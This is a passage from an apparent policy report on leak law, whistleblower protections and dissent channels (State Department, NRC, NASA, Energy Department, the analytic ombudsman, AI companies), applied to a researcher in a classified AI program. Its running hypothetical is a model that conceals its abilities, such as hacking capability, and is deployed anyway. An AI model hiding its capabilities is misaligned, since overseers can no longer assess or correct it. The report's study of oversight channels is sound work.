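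Congress made willful disclosure a crime with no exception for disclosures that benefit the public, and courts have declined to create one. Prosecutors do not have to prove a bad motive, so judges treat a good one as irrelevant and usually keep the jury from hearing about it. The Federation of American Scientists (2019) described a government motion to stop a defendant in a leak trial from arguing good motives or mentioning the possible prison sentence. The practice of excluding motive goes back to the trial of Daniel Ellsberg, who in 1971 leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Ellsberg went free because the government had wiretapped him and burgled his psychiatrist's office.

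Defendants can still contest whether a disclosure could do harm, though courts tend to accept the government's assessment. In *Morison*, one of the judges wrote that classification alone cannot prove potential harm, because the Espionage Act would then become the general secrecy law that Congress has refused to pass. The researcher could argue that the test results were harmless, but could not defend the disclosure by arguing that they were important.

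### Secrecy agreements and prepublication review

The government can also sue people it doesn't prosecute. Staff with access to sensitive compartmented information sign an agreement to submit any writing that might contain or derive from that information for review before showing it to anyone without clearance. The duty lasts for life. The government promises an answer within 30 working days, but reviews can take much longer.

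In *United States v. Marchetti* (1972), an appeals court allowed the CIA to enforce an agreement to submit writing for review before publication, but only to remove classified information that officials had not already made public. Reviewers may not delete criticism because it embarrasses the agency. But an author who skips the review can lose the book's earnings even if it contains no secrets, as Frank Snepp did. Five former officials later challenged the review system as slow and vague, and the same appeals court rejected their case in *Edgar v. Haines* (2021).

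A former member of a classified AI program who wants to publish a paper on how models conceal abilities would probably have to submit it for review, even if all the experiments used public models. A six-week wait is a long delay in AI research, and the reviewers may need advice from the program the author criticized. But approval gives the author some protection, because prosecutors would struggle to punish someone for publishing a text that the agency had approved.

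Federal law requires secrecy agreements to state that they do not override the right to report wrongdoing to Congress or an inspector general. OpenAI's old non-disparagement agreements, by contrast, left many former staff unsure whether they could speak to anyone.

### Thomas Drake

Drake was a senior NSA official who used the authorized channels before he spoke to a reporter. In September 2002, three former NSA employees and a congressional staff member complained to the Defense Department's inspector general about Trailblazer, an expensive surveillance program. According to the Washington Examiner's *Claim*, Drake confidentially supported the complaint while still at the agency. He helped with the audit that followed. POGO's *Inspector General’s Report Backs NSA Whistleblower’s Allegations of Waste* reports that the auditors' December 2004 findings supported the allegations, but the government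 kept the findings from the public for years.

Drake was also concerned that the NSA was illegally spying on Americans. According to *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing* (Delmas, 2015), Drake raised this concern with his superiors and two inspectors general, and gave unclassified documents to both intelligence committees. He later gave a *Baltimore Sun* reporter information about mismanagement at the NSA.

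In 2010 a grand jury indicted Drake on ten felony counts, five of them under the Espionage Act. Most of the Espionage Act charges concerned documents connected with the audit, which he had because he had helped an inspector general. The case collapsed after much of the material turned out to be unclassified or already public. Drake pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor, exceeding his authorized use of a computer, and received a year's probation and 240 hours of community service. Judge Richard Bennett called the government's conduct "unconscionable", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Handling of Drake Leak Case was “Unconscionable,” Court Said* (2011).

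Much of the dispute concerns how the government treated Drake. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Whistleblower Reprisal Investigation* describes his complaint that the NSA had punished him for taking part in the audit. John Crane, a former assistant inspector general at the Defense Department, later accused colleagues there of exposing the complainants and destroying records. If Crane is right, the office that received Drake's complaint helped to endanger him. Crane had inside knowledge but also a grievance, because the office had dismissed him in 2013, as Government Executive's *Fired Pentagon Whistleblower Goes Public in Attack on IG’s Office* (2016) notes.

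### Edward Snowden

In 2013 Snowden gave journalists a huge collection of secret NSA documents, including proof that the agency was collecting records of most Americans' phone calls. Prosecutors charged him with theft and two Espionage Act offenses, and he has lived in Russia since. The government also sued him for publishing his 2019 memoir without review, and won a judgment of more than $5 million. According to *The Public Interest Defense* (Thoelecke, 2026), he still could not argue in an American court that his disclosures had benefited the public.

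Edward Snowden says he raised concerns with more than ten officials. The NSA says it found only an April 2013 email in which he asked its lawyers whether executive orders could override statutes, and that email contained no complaint. The House intelligence committee found no evidence that he had taken his concerns to any oversight official. Even Delmas, who defends him, says he did not try to go up the chain of command.

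The Intercept's *Vindication for Edward Snowden From a New Player in NSA Whistleblowing Saga* (2016) argues that Snowden had good reason to avoid the authorized channels, because he knew what had happened to Drake. As a contractor, he also had no specific legal protection from retaliation at the time. Even with protection, a lawful report would have told the intelligence committees little, because they already knew about the phone records program and a secret court had repeatedly approved it. After the leak, a federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that the law had never authorized the program, and Congress ended the bulk collection that year.

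Snowden's critics have a stronger case when they object to the number of documents he took. The House committee said he took about 1.5 million, most of which concerned military and intelligence matters unrelated to Americans' privacy. He did not need those to expose the phone program. An employee comparing him with Drake could still conclude that complaining lawfully ended Drake's career, while leaking forced Snowden into exile but also changed the law.

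### Whether better channels prevent leaks

Supporters of whistleblower protection often argue that it helps to keep secrets. They reason that when authorized channels fail, conscientious employees either leak or stay silent. Both are worse than using a channel that works, so the government should protect people who use one. DeVine makes the argument cautiously, writing that staff who trust the process are "arguably" more likely to follow it.

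Some people have leaked after an internal complaint failed. Before Chelsea Manning gave files to WikiLeaks in 2010, she told a superior that Iraqi police had detained 15 people for printing political literature, and the superior told her to drop it. Jeffrey Sterling, a CIA officer, told the Senate intelligence committee that he was worried about a plan to pass flawed nuclear blueprints to Iran. A jury later convicted him of giving information about the plan to a reporter. But an employee whose complaint fails can also resign, ask for a transfer or keep pressing. Silence is probably the most common response, though nobody can count the people who choose it.

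A working channel is better when officials would fix a defect if they knew about it. The case for it is weaker when they already know and approve, as with the phone records. Bellaby (2017), in *The ethics of whistleblowing*, argues that extending secrecy to overseers merely adds another group the public can't observe. If the inspector general and the committees agreed with the program's leaders about using the model, the channel would have worked as designed, but the researcher might be as worried as before.

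The conclusion also assumes that legal protection makes people trust the channels, and that this trust prevents leaks. There is little evidence to test either assumption. Serious leaks continued after Congress strengthened the protections in 2014 and 2018, but we cannot know how many more there would have been without those changes.

Some people would leak no matter what channels existed. Jack Teixeira, an Air National Guardsman, posted secret documents in an online chat room, apparently to impress his friends. General David Petraeus gave classified notebooks to his biographer. Neither was trying to correct a problem, so neither had a reason to go to an inspector general. Someone who thinks the government should not build advanced AI might also reject any answer short of closing the program.

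Better channels would still help despite this objection, though less. One employee with broad access can copy an enormous amount of material, so diverting even a few conscientious leakers would be valuable. Harsher punishment might also reduce leaks, but mainly by making worried people keep quiet, and the people running the program would then learn nothing about the defect. Protecting whistleblowers also carries a risk, because every complaint reveals the secret to more people. That risk is small if the complaint goes to a few investigators who already have clearances.

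### When leaking might be justified

An illegal act can still be morally right. In his 2013 book *Secrets and Leaks*, the political theorist Rahul Sagar sets five conditions for a justified leak, which Aftergood (2014) quotes in a review also titled *Secrets and Leaks*. The disclosure must reveal an abuse of public authority, rest on "clear and convincing evidence", not threaten public safety disproportionately, and be as limited as possible. The leaker must also act openly, except when exposing gross wrongdoing.

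Sagar thinks courts and Congress cannot reliably expose the abuse of secrecy, so leaks remain necessary even though they let insiders manipulate public debate. He would still keep leaking illegal, because no single official can be sure which disclosures will serve the public. Shafer (2014), in *Live and Let Leak*, objects that Sagar overestimates the damage leaks do and that his conditions are too restrictive to be practical. Aftergood instead argues that Sagar gives up too quickly on official remedies. One such remedy, a government panel that reviews classification decisions, fully overturned 27% of those it examined from 1996 to 2012 and partly overturned another 41%.

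Delmas, a philosopher, objects that leakers take over a democratic government's decision about where to draw the boundaries around state secrets. She calls this "political vigilantism". She doesn't think the wrong is simply the broken promise, since a promise to conceal a serious wrong may not bind. In her view, leaking can be justified if the government is hiding serious wrongdoing, or a policy that citizens ought to know about and debate. The leaker should normally try lawful means first, unless they would be useless, and must take serious care to limit the harm.

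Sagar's and Delmas's theories differ on the researcher's case. Neither a model that conceals its abilities nor a mistaken decision to use it is an abuse of authority, so a leak would fail Sagar's first condition. Delmas could accept that the public ought to know its government is relying on such a model, but she would expect the researcher to have tried the inspector general and the committees first. The researcher may also be unaware of a safeguard in another compartment. On the evidence the researcher has, Sagar's caution seems right. That caution would be harder to defend if managers had hidden the result from the officials who approved the model.

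People also disagree about whether a justified leaker should accept punishment. Judge T. S. Ellis, who heard the lobbyists' case, said that someone might rightly break the law to save the country, but "then one has to take the consequences". Aftergood finds Snowden's flight more troubling than his broken secrecy agreement. But leakers who stand trial can't explain their reasons to the jury if the judge excludes them. Boot's *No Right to Classified Public Whistleblowing* proposes keeping leaking illegal, with no individual right to do it, but letting defendants argue in court that their disclosure was justified.

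### Canada's limited defense

Canada has had such a defense since 2001, in section 15 of the *Foreign Interference and Security of Information Act* (1985), known until 2024 as the Security of Information Act. The defense applies to people "permanently bound to secrecy", who include current and former staff of the main intelligence agencies. They face up to 14 years in prison for revealing "special operational information", which includes weaknesses in the methods Canada uses to collect or analyze intelligence secretly. A hidden flaw in an intelligence agency's AI model would probably count.

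The accused has to prove the defense, and the court must consider its parts in order. First, the accused must have acted to reveal a crime that they reasonably believed someone had committed, or was about to commit, while working for the government. If so, the court decides whether the public interest in the disclosure outweighs the public interest in secrecy. It considers how serious the crime was, how much harm the disclosure risked, whether the accused revealed more than necessary, and whether they had reasonable alternatives.

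Before going public, the person must normally give the concern and all relevant information to the head of their department. If the department head doesn't respond within a reasonable time, the person must go to the National Security and Intelligence Review Agency, an independent watchdog, and wait again. The text is unclear about what happens if the department head responds but rejects the concern. A person can skip these steps only if disclosure is necessary to avoid death or grievous bodily harm.

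The defense would not help the researcher, because it is not a crime for a model to hide its abilities or for leaders to accept that risk. The exception for death and injury would not help either, since it removes only the duty to report internally first. The defense could apply if managers had criminally falsified a test result. Snowden would also have had trouble using it, because he made no formal complaint and took far more than he needed.

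No court has yet given whistleblowers much guidance on section 15. In 2023 Cameron Ortis, a former police intelligence official, went on trial for leaking secrets. CTV News' *Top secret national security data behind precedent setting Canadian spy trial* quoted a former Canadian intelligence manager who called the case "a first for Canada". His lawyer said Ortis had acted on a "clear and grave threat", according to The Canadian Press' *Accused RCMP leaker acted on 'clear and grave threat,' defence lawyer says* (2023). The jury convicted him, and a judge sentenced him to 14 years. Ortis said he was working against a threat, not exposing an official's crime, so the case offers little evidence of how a whistleblower would fare.

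Canada allows a public-interest defense without giving every employee permission to publish. Congress could adopt Canada's requirements that employees report internally first and disclose no more than necessary. To cover AI safety, the defense would also have to apply to disclosures about serious dangers that involve no crime. Juries would then have to judge technical forecasts, perhaps in closed court, which is a good reason to limit the defense to grave dangers backed by strong evidence.

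### When the warning contains the secret

A warning about an AI model can contain information that other people could use at once, unlike the Pentagon Papers, which described decisions that were already years old. For example, a researcher's evidence might be a method for bringing out hacking abilities that the model doesn't normally show. Outside experts would need that method to check the claim, but a foreign intelligence service with a similar model could use it to get the same abilities.

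Delmas recommends that leakers work with journalists to edit out dangerous details. Editors can remove the name of an undercover agent without weakening a story about illegal surveillance. In an AI case, the details they would remove may be the ones that make the warning credible. An edited story might say only that a model failed a safety test and that managers used it anyway. A rival would gain little from that, but officials could reply that the test was flawed, and without the missing details no outsider could tell who was right.

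The most valuable AI secrets can be very short. A few sentences might explain how to train a model at a tenth of the cost, and a competitor could use them without stealing the model. Even the news that a secret project has succeeded could persuade a rival government to start its own. Since the Espionage Act covers information that could help any foreign nation, prosecutors could easily argue that it applies to almost any leak about advanced AI.

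Warnings about poor security have a similar problem, because a report that a laboratory's model would be easy to steal tells thieves where to try. Computer security researchers often handle this by telling the company first and publishing after it has had time to fix the flaw. In a classified program, publishing remains unlawful even after the flaw is fixed.

Some AI secrets lose their value quickly. A training method that gives one country an advantage this spring may appear in public papers by next year, whereas exposing an informant can get that person killed at any time. But an employee deciding whether to leak usually can't tell what rivals already know. An inspector general with access to the compartment can read the complete logs without giving them to a rival. If neither that office nor the committees will act, the employee has no safe way to prove the danger to anyone else.

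## How existing dissent channels work and what they have achieved

The researcher's complaint is that the program's leaders read the evidence and made the wrong decision. An inspector general might find no misconduct and could treat the complaint as the kind of policy disagreement that the ICWPA excludes. The researcher needs someone who understands the test and has the authority to change the decision.

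Dissent channels let employees object to decisions, in some cases while a decision is still a draft and there may be no violation to report. If a dissenter's message does not also count as a protected disclosure, the dissenter's only protection is usually the agency's own promise not to retaliate.

### The State Department's Dissent Channel

In November 1970, more than 50 American diplomats signed a letter opposing the invasion of Cambodia. After the letter leaked, President Nixon demanded that the State Department fire them. The department did not fire them, and in February 1971 it gave staff a formal right to dissent.

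At first, nobody at the State Department was required to act on a dissent. An association of younger officers objected and asked for an office that would answer dissents, according to Berndt and Holzer's *The State Department Dissent Channel*. In April 1972 the department gave that job to the Policy Planning Staff, the Secretary of State's in-house advisers, who still do it.

Any U.S. citizen employee can use the State Department's dissent channel. In the 1998 text of its rules, *Dissent Channel*, the department committed itself to "serious, high-level review and response". The Policy Planning Staff shows each message to a few senior officials, normally acknowledges it within two working days, and replies on the substance within 30 to 60 working days. Meanwhile, the disputed policy stays in force and the dissenter must keep carrying it out. The department keeps dissenters' names confidential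 and forbids reprisals.

The State Department's Dissent Channel gets little use. Berndt and Holzer count 404 messages in the department's retired files from 1972 to 2017, an average of almost nine a year, with a peak of 33 in 1977. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Department of State's “Dissent Channel”* explains that secrecy makes the messages hard to count.

There is no public figure for how many dissent messages changed a decision. Berndt and Holzer say that messages have prompted reviews, altered policies and shifted timetables, but the recent examples remain classified. Both worked at the State Department, and Holzer used to oversee the channel, so they have seen files that outsiders have not, but they also have a reason to think well of it. They concede that the message often called the first dissent, a 1971 telegram from Dhaka about mass killings by Pakistan's army, changed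 nothing at the time. The department soon recalled Archer Blood, the consul who had authorized it.

### Syria, the travel ban and Kabul

Three more recent messages became public through leaks. In one, from June 2016, 51 diplomats urged military strikes on the Syrian government, which had repeatedly broken a ceasefire. Secretary of State John Kerry met some of them, but President Obama did not change his policy. President Trump struck a Syrian air base in April 2017 after a chemical attack, but there is no public evidence that the message influenced him.

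About 1,000 staff signed a message in January 2017 against Trump's first travel ban, which suspended entry from seven mostly Muslim countries. Trump's press secretary, Sean Spicer, said they should "either get with the program or they can go". Lawsuits, rather than the message, led courts to block the ban within days and the administration to replace it later.

The third message came closest to affecting events. On July 13, 2021, 23 staff at the embassy in Kabul warned that the Afghan government could collapse soon after American troops left. They wanted flights to begin by August 1 for Afghans who had worked with the United States. The White House announced an evacuation program the next day, but officials had already been planning it, so the message probably did not cause it. Kabul fell on August 15. Secretary of State Antony Blinken later testified that he had taken the message into account,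 but this cannot be verified.

In 2023 Michael McCaul, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, subpoenaed the message. The department resisted, arguing that disclosure would discourage future dissenters, and let members read a redacted copy only after McCaul threatened to hold Blinken in contempt. People do write more frankly when they expect few readers, but confidentiality also keeps Congress from finding out what officials knew.

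### Whether diplomats can still use it

In March 2025, ten officers submitted a message opposing the dismantling of USAID, the foreign aid agency, according to The Foreign Service Journal's *Defending Development* (2026). The American Foreign Service Association (AFSA), the diplomats' union, gave them an award for it. According to the Journal, which is AFSA's magazine, the message prompted inquiries from Congress. The administration still dismantled USAID.

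The State Department's dissent channel still existed on paper in May 2026. The department then exempted messages sent through it from the rules requiring staff to submit public statements for review, and told potential recruits that they could use an internal channel to dissent on specific issues.

It is less clear whether staff would feel safe using the channel. AFSA's *Trust is Gone* (2026) draws on 1,061 responses to a survey of the union's members in August and September 2026. Some respondents described pressure to make reports from abroad match Washington's political views, and said unwelcome news went unreported. AFSA is in open conflict with the administration, and unhappy members may have been more likely to respond, so the survey cannot show how common this is.

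The department can also change the rules on its own. The Foreign Service Journal's *FAM Changes* (2026) counts 43 substantive changes that the department has made to the personnel section of its manual since early 2025 without officially consulting the union. The Dissent Channel's ban on reprisals is in another part of the same manual.

### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's two procedures

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, has one procedure for disputes over drafts and another for disputes over positions it has already adopted.

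Before the NRC issues a document such as a license approval, the staff responsible for it sign to show that they agree. Under the rules in NRC (2020), an employee who wrote, contributed to or reviewed the draft can file a non-concurrence, which means refusing to sign and explaining why on a form. Contractors cannot file one, and employees normally have to try informal discussion first.

A coordinator then writes a summary of the dispute, which the employee corrects until the two agree on it. This helps avoid the easy mistake of answering a weaker objection than the one the employee made. The employee can ask for a written evaluation, and the completed form goes to everyone who must sign the document. People who have already signed can withdraw their agreement after reading the form.

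A senior manager, normally one level above the person who will issue the document, approves the response. The NRC normally cannot issue the document before then, though in rare cases the signer can go ahead after coordinating with the head of the enforcement office, which runs the procedure. There is no fixed deadline, but managers should extend the document's schedule if necessary and may not blame the employee for the delay. The employee cannot remain anonymous, since only a few people work on any draft.

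Once the NRC has adopted a position, an employee or contractor can file a differing professional opinion. The rules in NRC (2023) require the filer to identify the position, propose an alternative, and say what would happen if the agency rejected that alternative. The filer can suggest members for a panel of NRC experts who did not work on the disputed issue. The panel reports to a senior official, usually the head of an office or region, who makes the decision and explains it in writing.

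The NRC aims to decide within 135 business days, or a little over six months. An employee who loses can appeal to the agency's top manager or, for some offices, to the commissioners, and the NRC aims to decide the appeal within another 77 business days. Contractors cannot appeal. Managers can act at once if a filing suggests an immediate danger, but otherwise the disputed position stays in force. To save time, the official who runs the program can first bring the two sides together to try to settle the matter within ten business days of screening the filing.

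A Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) employee who wants confidentiality can ask a manager to file the dissenting opinion and relay messages. The procedure excludes anonymous filings, which the NRC sends to investigators or to its program for handling allegations.

The NRC forbids retaliation and tells managers not to count a filing against anyone in a performance appraisal. Its inspector general can investigate reprisals, and a dissenter can still go to the Office of Special Counsel or Congress. Both procedures exclude people appointed to policy-making posts, in wording similar to the exclusion in the Whistleblower Protection Act.

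### What NRC staff say about using them

Charts in the NRC's *Raising a Differing View in an Innovative Environment*, which run to 2019, show at most about 25 non-concurrences and ten differing professional opinions a year. In the early 2010s, the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Non-Concurrence Process* called the process valuable and found that staff generally carried it out as intended, though it could be improved.

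People who had used the procedures were much less positive. Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014) describes an internal survey in which three quarters of participants reported poor performance reviews after objecting. Some 63% felt excluded from work activities, and a quarter said supervisors or colleagues had verbally abused them. Only 32% thought the agency had fully considered their views before it decided. These are the dissenters' own accounts, and some of them may have deserved a poor review, but the inspector general's office substantiated several of the claims about reviews.

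The Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigns for stricter nuclear safety, reports in *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture* that only 15% of NRC staff would be willing to raise a safety concern through a differing professional opinion, and that 53% said their co-workers would not use non-concurrence. These figures might partly reflect a preference for talking to a supervisor, which the NRC recommends.

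Other figures are too unreliable to use. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* notes that in one NRC study, 100% of respondents in 2016 reported negative consequences from filing a differing professional opinion. Staff file so few of these opinions that the figure could represent only a handful of people.

The NRC reviewed both procedures in 2018. Harrison (2018), in *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*, collected more than 400 concerns about them from interviews, surveys and earlier reviews, and the agency's records confirmed the complaints about delay. Harrison warns against judging the procedures by the number of filings, because fewer filings could mean that managers had started to settle disputes informally or that staff had given up.

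Harrison also found wide agreement among interviewees that the NRC should keep both procedures even if they never changed a decision, because staff deserve a formal answer. That is a decent reason to keep a channel, but it sets a very low standard, since an engineer who thinks a reactor is unsafe wants the agency to fix it.

Michael Peck, a former senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, tried both routes. He argued that the plant should not run until its owner showed that key equipment could withstand shaking from nearby faults. He refused to concur with an NRC document on the subject, and in 2013 he filed a differing professional opinion. The panel disagreed, and in September 2014 the agency's top manager rejected his appeal. Peck received a full technical answer, and the plant kept running throughout.

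Each non-concurrence form records how the dispute ended. On one that the NRC released, apparently from 2025, the employee "continued to non-concur". The NRC could publish counts of these outcomes, but they would not show whether employees who finally agreed had won the argument or been persuaded.

Both procedures were still part of the NRC's rules in 2026, but the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025) had urged the agency to decide differing professional opinions faster and settle more of them without escalation. These changes could help dissenters, who also complain of delay, as long as managers do not use them to talk staff out of filing.

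President Trump ordered an overhaul of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in May 2025. In a September 2026 letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), Representative Marcy Kaptur and Senator Patty Murray, both Democrats, asked for every non-concurrence and differing professional opinion about the resulting changes, along with management's responses. The overhaul covers 27 rulemakings and 71 guidance documents. If the NRC hands over the files, Congress will learn without a leak where the agency's experts disagreed.

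### The Energy Department

The Energy Department has its own procedure for differing professional opinions, which both federal staff and contractors' employees can use. A panel of experts reviews the dispute, and a senior manager gives a written decision. Harrison's review drew on a contact who handled such opinions for the department's nuclear weapons agency, which means the agency was taking part in 2018. The procedure's status in 2026 is unclear.

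This channel covers only technical disputes about the environment, safety and health. A laboratory researcher who thinks an AI model could take over equipment that handles plutonium would probably qualify, but one who thinks the model hides its hacking ability might first have to show how that could hurt someone.

Workers at the department's sites have stronger rights when the danger is physical. Federal safety rules (10 CFR part 851) let contractors' employees refuse a task if they reasonably believe it could kill or seriously injure them and there is no time to get the hazard corrected another way. They can also stop work when they discover a serious hazard, and they do not have to prove their technical case before doing either.

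The department's best-known technical dispute did not go through the dissent procedure. In 2010 Walter Tamosaitis, an engineer for a contractor at the Hanford nuclear site in Washington State, warned that a planned waste treatment plant might not mix radioactive waste safely, and within days he was off the project. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent federal body, investigated and in 2011 criticized the project's treatment of technical dissent. The department later held up construction of parts of the plant while engineers worked on the mixing problems. Tamosaitis settled with his employer for $4.1 million in 2015. To get a fair hearing for his warning, he had needed an outside body with its own engineers and the power to demand a public answer from the Secretary of Energy.

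### NASA after the Columbia accident

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on February 1, 2003, killing its seven astronauts. Foam had hit the wing during launch, and engineers had asked for pictures of the damage while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers did not pursue the requests. The accident investigators found that engineers had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when managers should have had to prove it was safe.

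The investigators recommended a technical authority independent of the shuttle program. NASA now has engineering, safety and medical officials whose funding and careers do not depend on a project's manager. They can refuse requests to depart from technical requirements. If a decision puts people at risk, these officials must agree that the risk is acceptable, and the people who will bear it, usually the astronauts, must consent.

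NASA also has a procedure for formal dissent. A member of a project team who disagrees with a decision can support it anyway or ask higher management to review it. For a review, the two sides write a joint memorandum that sets out the facts they agree on and each side's position. The next level of management decides, and the dissenter can appeal up to the head of NASA. The rules call for a timely answer but set no general deadline. The project manager can usually continue at the project's own risk during the review. Harrison notes that NASA also lets staff submit differing views anonymously and has an ombudsman to help them.

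In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its safety chief opposed launching the shuttle Discovery because foam might again break off its fuel tank. Administrator Michael Griffin heard them out and overruled them. The two officials did not try to stop the launch, because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery returned safely in July. The dissent did not change the decision, but everyone involved knew the objection and why Griffin had rejected it.

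A later dispute had the opposite outcome. In the summer of 2024, engineers from NASA and Boeing disagreed for weeks about faulty thrusters on Boeing's Starliner capsule, which had carried two astronauts to the International Space Station. In August, NASA decided to bring the capsule back empty. It is hard to say how much the formal procedure contributed, because the engineers had already raised their doubts in ordinary meetings, and that openness may be the best result a dissent procedure can have.

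Some staff think NASA has since gone backward. In July 2025, several hundred current and former employees, many of them anonymous, backed the Voyager Declaration, a public letter that objected to budget and staff cuts and to weakening technical authority for reasons other than safety. NASA last issued a full edition of its main rules on formal dissent in 2021, and it is unclear how well the procedure works after the cuts.

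### The analytic ombudsman

Intelligence analysts can take disputes about whether politics or bias has distorted their work to an analytic ombudsman. Congress required the Director of National Intelligence to establish this role in 2004, after the agencies had wrongly concluded that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. The ombudsman hears analysts in confidence, counsels them, settles disputes and looks into complaints. The ombudsman can recommend changes to an assessment but cannot order an agency to rewrite it, and the agency can issue it without waiting for the ombudsman's view.

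In January 2021 the ombudsman, Barry Zulauf, told the Senate intelligence committee that politics had affected reporting on foreign interference in the 2020 election. He found that some analysts had hesitated to call China's actions interference because they disliked the administration's policies. Analysts working on Russia complained that managers had held back their findings. Zulauf was willing to criticize both sides, but his report came two months after the election.

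Analysts also have a recent reason to be careful. In May 2025 Tulsi Gabbard dismissed the two top officials of the National Intelligence Council, soon after the council concluded that Venezuela's government was probably not directing a criminal gang. That conclusion contradicted a claim the administration had used to justify deportations. Gabbard's office accused the two officials of politicizing intelligence.

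In December 2025, the U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) ordered an annual survey on analytic objectivity across the intelligence community. For two years, the NSA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the intelligence branches of the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security must also survey their own staff. They must ask whether analysts see bias or political pressure, and whether those who raised concerns took them to an ombudsman or similar office. The answers could show how many people with concerns do not use these offices, which complaint counts cannot show.

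The same law requires separate training on analytic standards, including how to report a concern. It also requires the agencies to list each intelligence product reported to the ombudsman during the year, so Congress evidently expected the office to continue.

The channel would help few people who build or test AI models. An analyst could use it to complain if a manager slanted an assessment of China's AI program. But a tester who objects when a manager accepts the risk of using an American model has a different kind of dispute, and the test report may not be an intelligence product.

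### AI companies

The leading AI companies also have internal channels, but they built them mostly for reporting rule violations. OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy offers an anonymous hotline and forbids retaliation against people who report suspected violations of law or company policy. The company's 2025 Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it handles dangerous capabilities in its models, refers staff to the same policy if they suspect the company is violating the framework.

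The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy let staff anonymously report possible breaches to the official in charge of the policy, or to members of the board if the complaint was about that official. Anthropic also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly. It rewrote the policy in February 2026. Google's general code of conduct offers a helpline that accepts anonymous reports of misconduct.

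SB 53 requires large developers to have an anonymous reporting channel and to give each person who uses it monthly updates on what the company is doing about the report. The company must also share reports and responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter.

None of this clearly helps an engineer who accepts that a model passed every required test but still thinks the company should not release it. The company could investigate, find no breach and close the case without convening independent experts or delaying the release. These policies protect anonymity better than most government channels do, but the companies have published little about how often staff use them or what happens afterward.

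### What goes with a changed decision

| Channel | Who may use it | Who answers, and when | Does the decision wait? | Can the dissenter stay unnamed? | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State Department Dissent Channel | U.S. citizen employees | Policy Planning Staff, normally in 30 to 60 working days | No | Name confidential to a few officials | Still in department rules in May |
| NRC non-concurrence | Employees working on the document | Senior manager above the signer; no fixed deadline | Normally yes | No | Still in the rules |
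| NRC differing professional opinion | Employees and contractors | Senior official, after a panel; goal of 135 business days | No | Yes, if a manager files it for them | Still in the rules |
| Energy Department differing professional opinion | Federal and contractor staff | Senior manager, after a panel | Not automatically | Unclear | Unclear |
| NASA formal dissent | Project staff | Each higher level of management; no general deadline | Usually not | Through a separate anonymous option | 2021 rules; condition after staff cuts unclear |
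| Analytic ombudsman | Intelligence analysts | The ombudsman; no fixed deadline | No | Complaint kept confidential | Congress assumed it would continue |
| AI company policies | Employees, sometimes others | Company officials; monthly updates where SB 53 applies | No | Usually yes | SB 53 requires one at large developers |

In nearly all of these channels, the dissenter's main protection is an internal ban on retaliation.

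No agency publishes the share of dissents that changed a decision. The comparison therefore rests on a few cases, most of which are known through leaks or because the dispute was already famous. Successful dissents may be the least visible, since a manager who corrects a draft has no reason to announce it.

With that warning, timing seems to matter most. Starliner's astronauts were still on the station when engineers raised their doubts, so NASA could choose another way to bring them home. The diplomats who opposed the travel ban objected after the President had signed the order. Non-concurrence is the only procedure in the table that normally holds up a decision, which gives managers a practical reason to settle the dispute. It also lets a stubborn employee cause some delay, which may be why the NRC limits it to people working on the document.

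The person who answers a dissent also needs power over the decision. The Policy Planning Staff could write a thoughtful reply about Syria, but only the President could order strikes. NASA's technical authorities can withhold an approval that a project needs. An NRC panel falls between the two, because it is independent of the disputed work but only advises an official who may have supported that work.

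Large numbers of signatures do not seem to help. About 1,000 people signed the travel ban message and 23 signed the one from Kabul, but the Kabul message made requests that officials could carry out in the time available. Narrow requests are easier to grant, so a better record would not prove that they were better argued.

A dissent is most likely to be filed away without action when it challenges a settled policy and only the officials responsible for that policy read it. Even then, the record can be useful later if others can read it. The NRC normally lets all its staff read completed non-concurrence forms and sometimes releases them to the public. Harrison notes that staff survey results at the Food and Drug Administration improved after the agency made differing opinions much more visible.

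## What a channel for a classified AI program would need

An inspector general can lawfully hear the researcher's evidence but may have no staff who can judge whether the second test was sound. Most of the people who can judge it work for the program whose leaders deployed the model. A better channel would connect the inspector general with such experts before the model had been running for months.

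*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) offers the fullest proposal for such a channel. Drawing on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance, Hastings-Woodhouse considers a scenario in which the US government has taken over the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or beats people at every kind of mental work. Whistleblower groups have drafted legal changes for intelligence staff, and other authors have written rules for AI workers, but neither had classified AI programs in mind.

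### A recipient who can judge the evidence

In *AI Whistleblowing Law*, a guide for legislators, Ganz and Koch (2026) argue that any agency receiving AI disclosures needs technical experts on staff or readily available. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that GAO or the ordinary inspectors general have enough of them. She suggests a special inspector general for the project, like the ones Congress created for the reconstruction of Afghanistan and the 2008 bank bailout.

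Legal powers alone would not fill the gap. Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026) reports that the House's fiscal 2027 intelligence bill would give the intelligence community's inspector general the law enforcement authority that other senior inspectors general have. Christopher Fox, the inspector general, argues that it would help his office preserve evidence and protect whistleblowers. The authority could help if managers had deleted the researcher's retest, but an investigator cannot use a search warrant to determine whether a model was hiding its abilities.

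Reviewers hired for their technical skill might still not be skilled enough. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that people who know both auditing and AI are rare, and she cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most had not heard of basic ideas about catastrophic risk. A government project might have hired most of the people who know the field. Its reviewers would then either be less skilled than the staff they review or have recently worked with them. A reviewer who is confident but wrong could clear a dangerous model or hold up a safe one.

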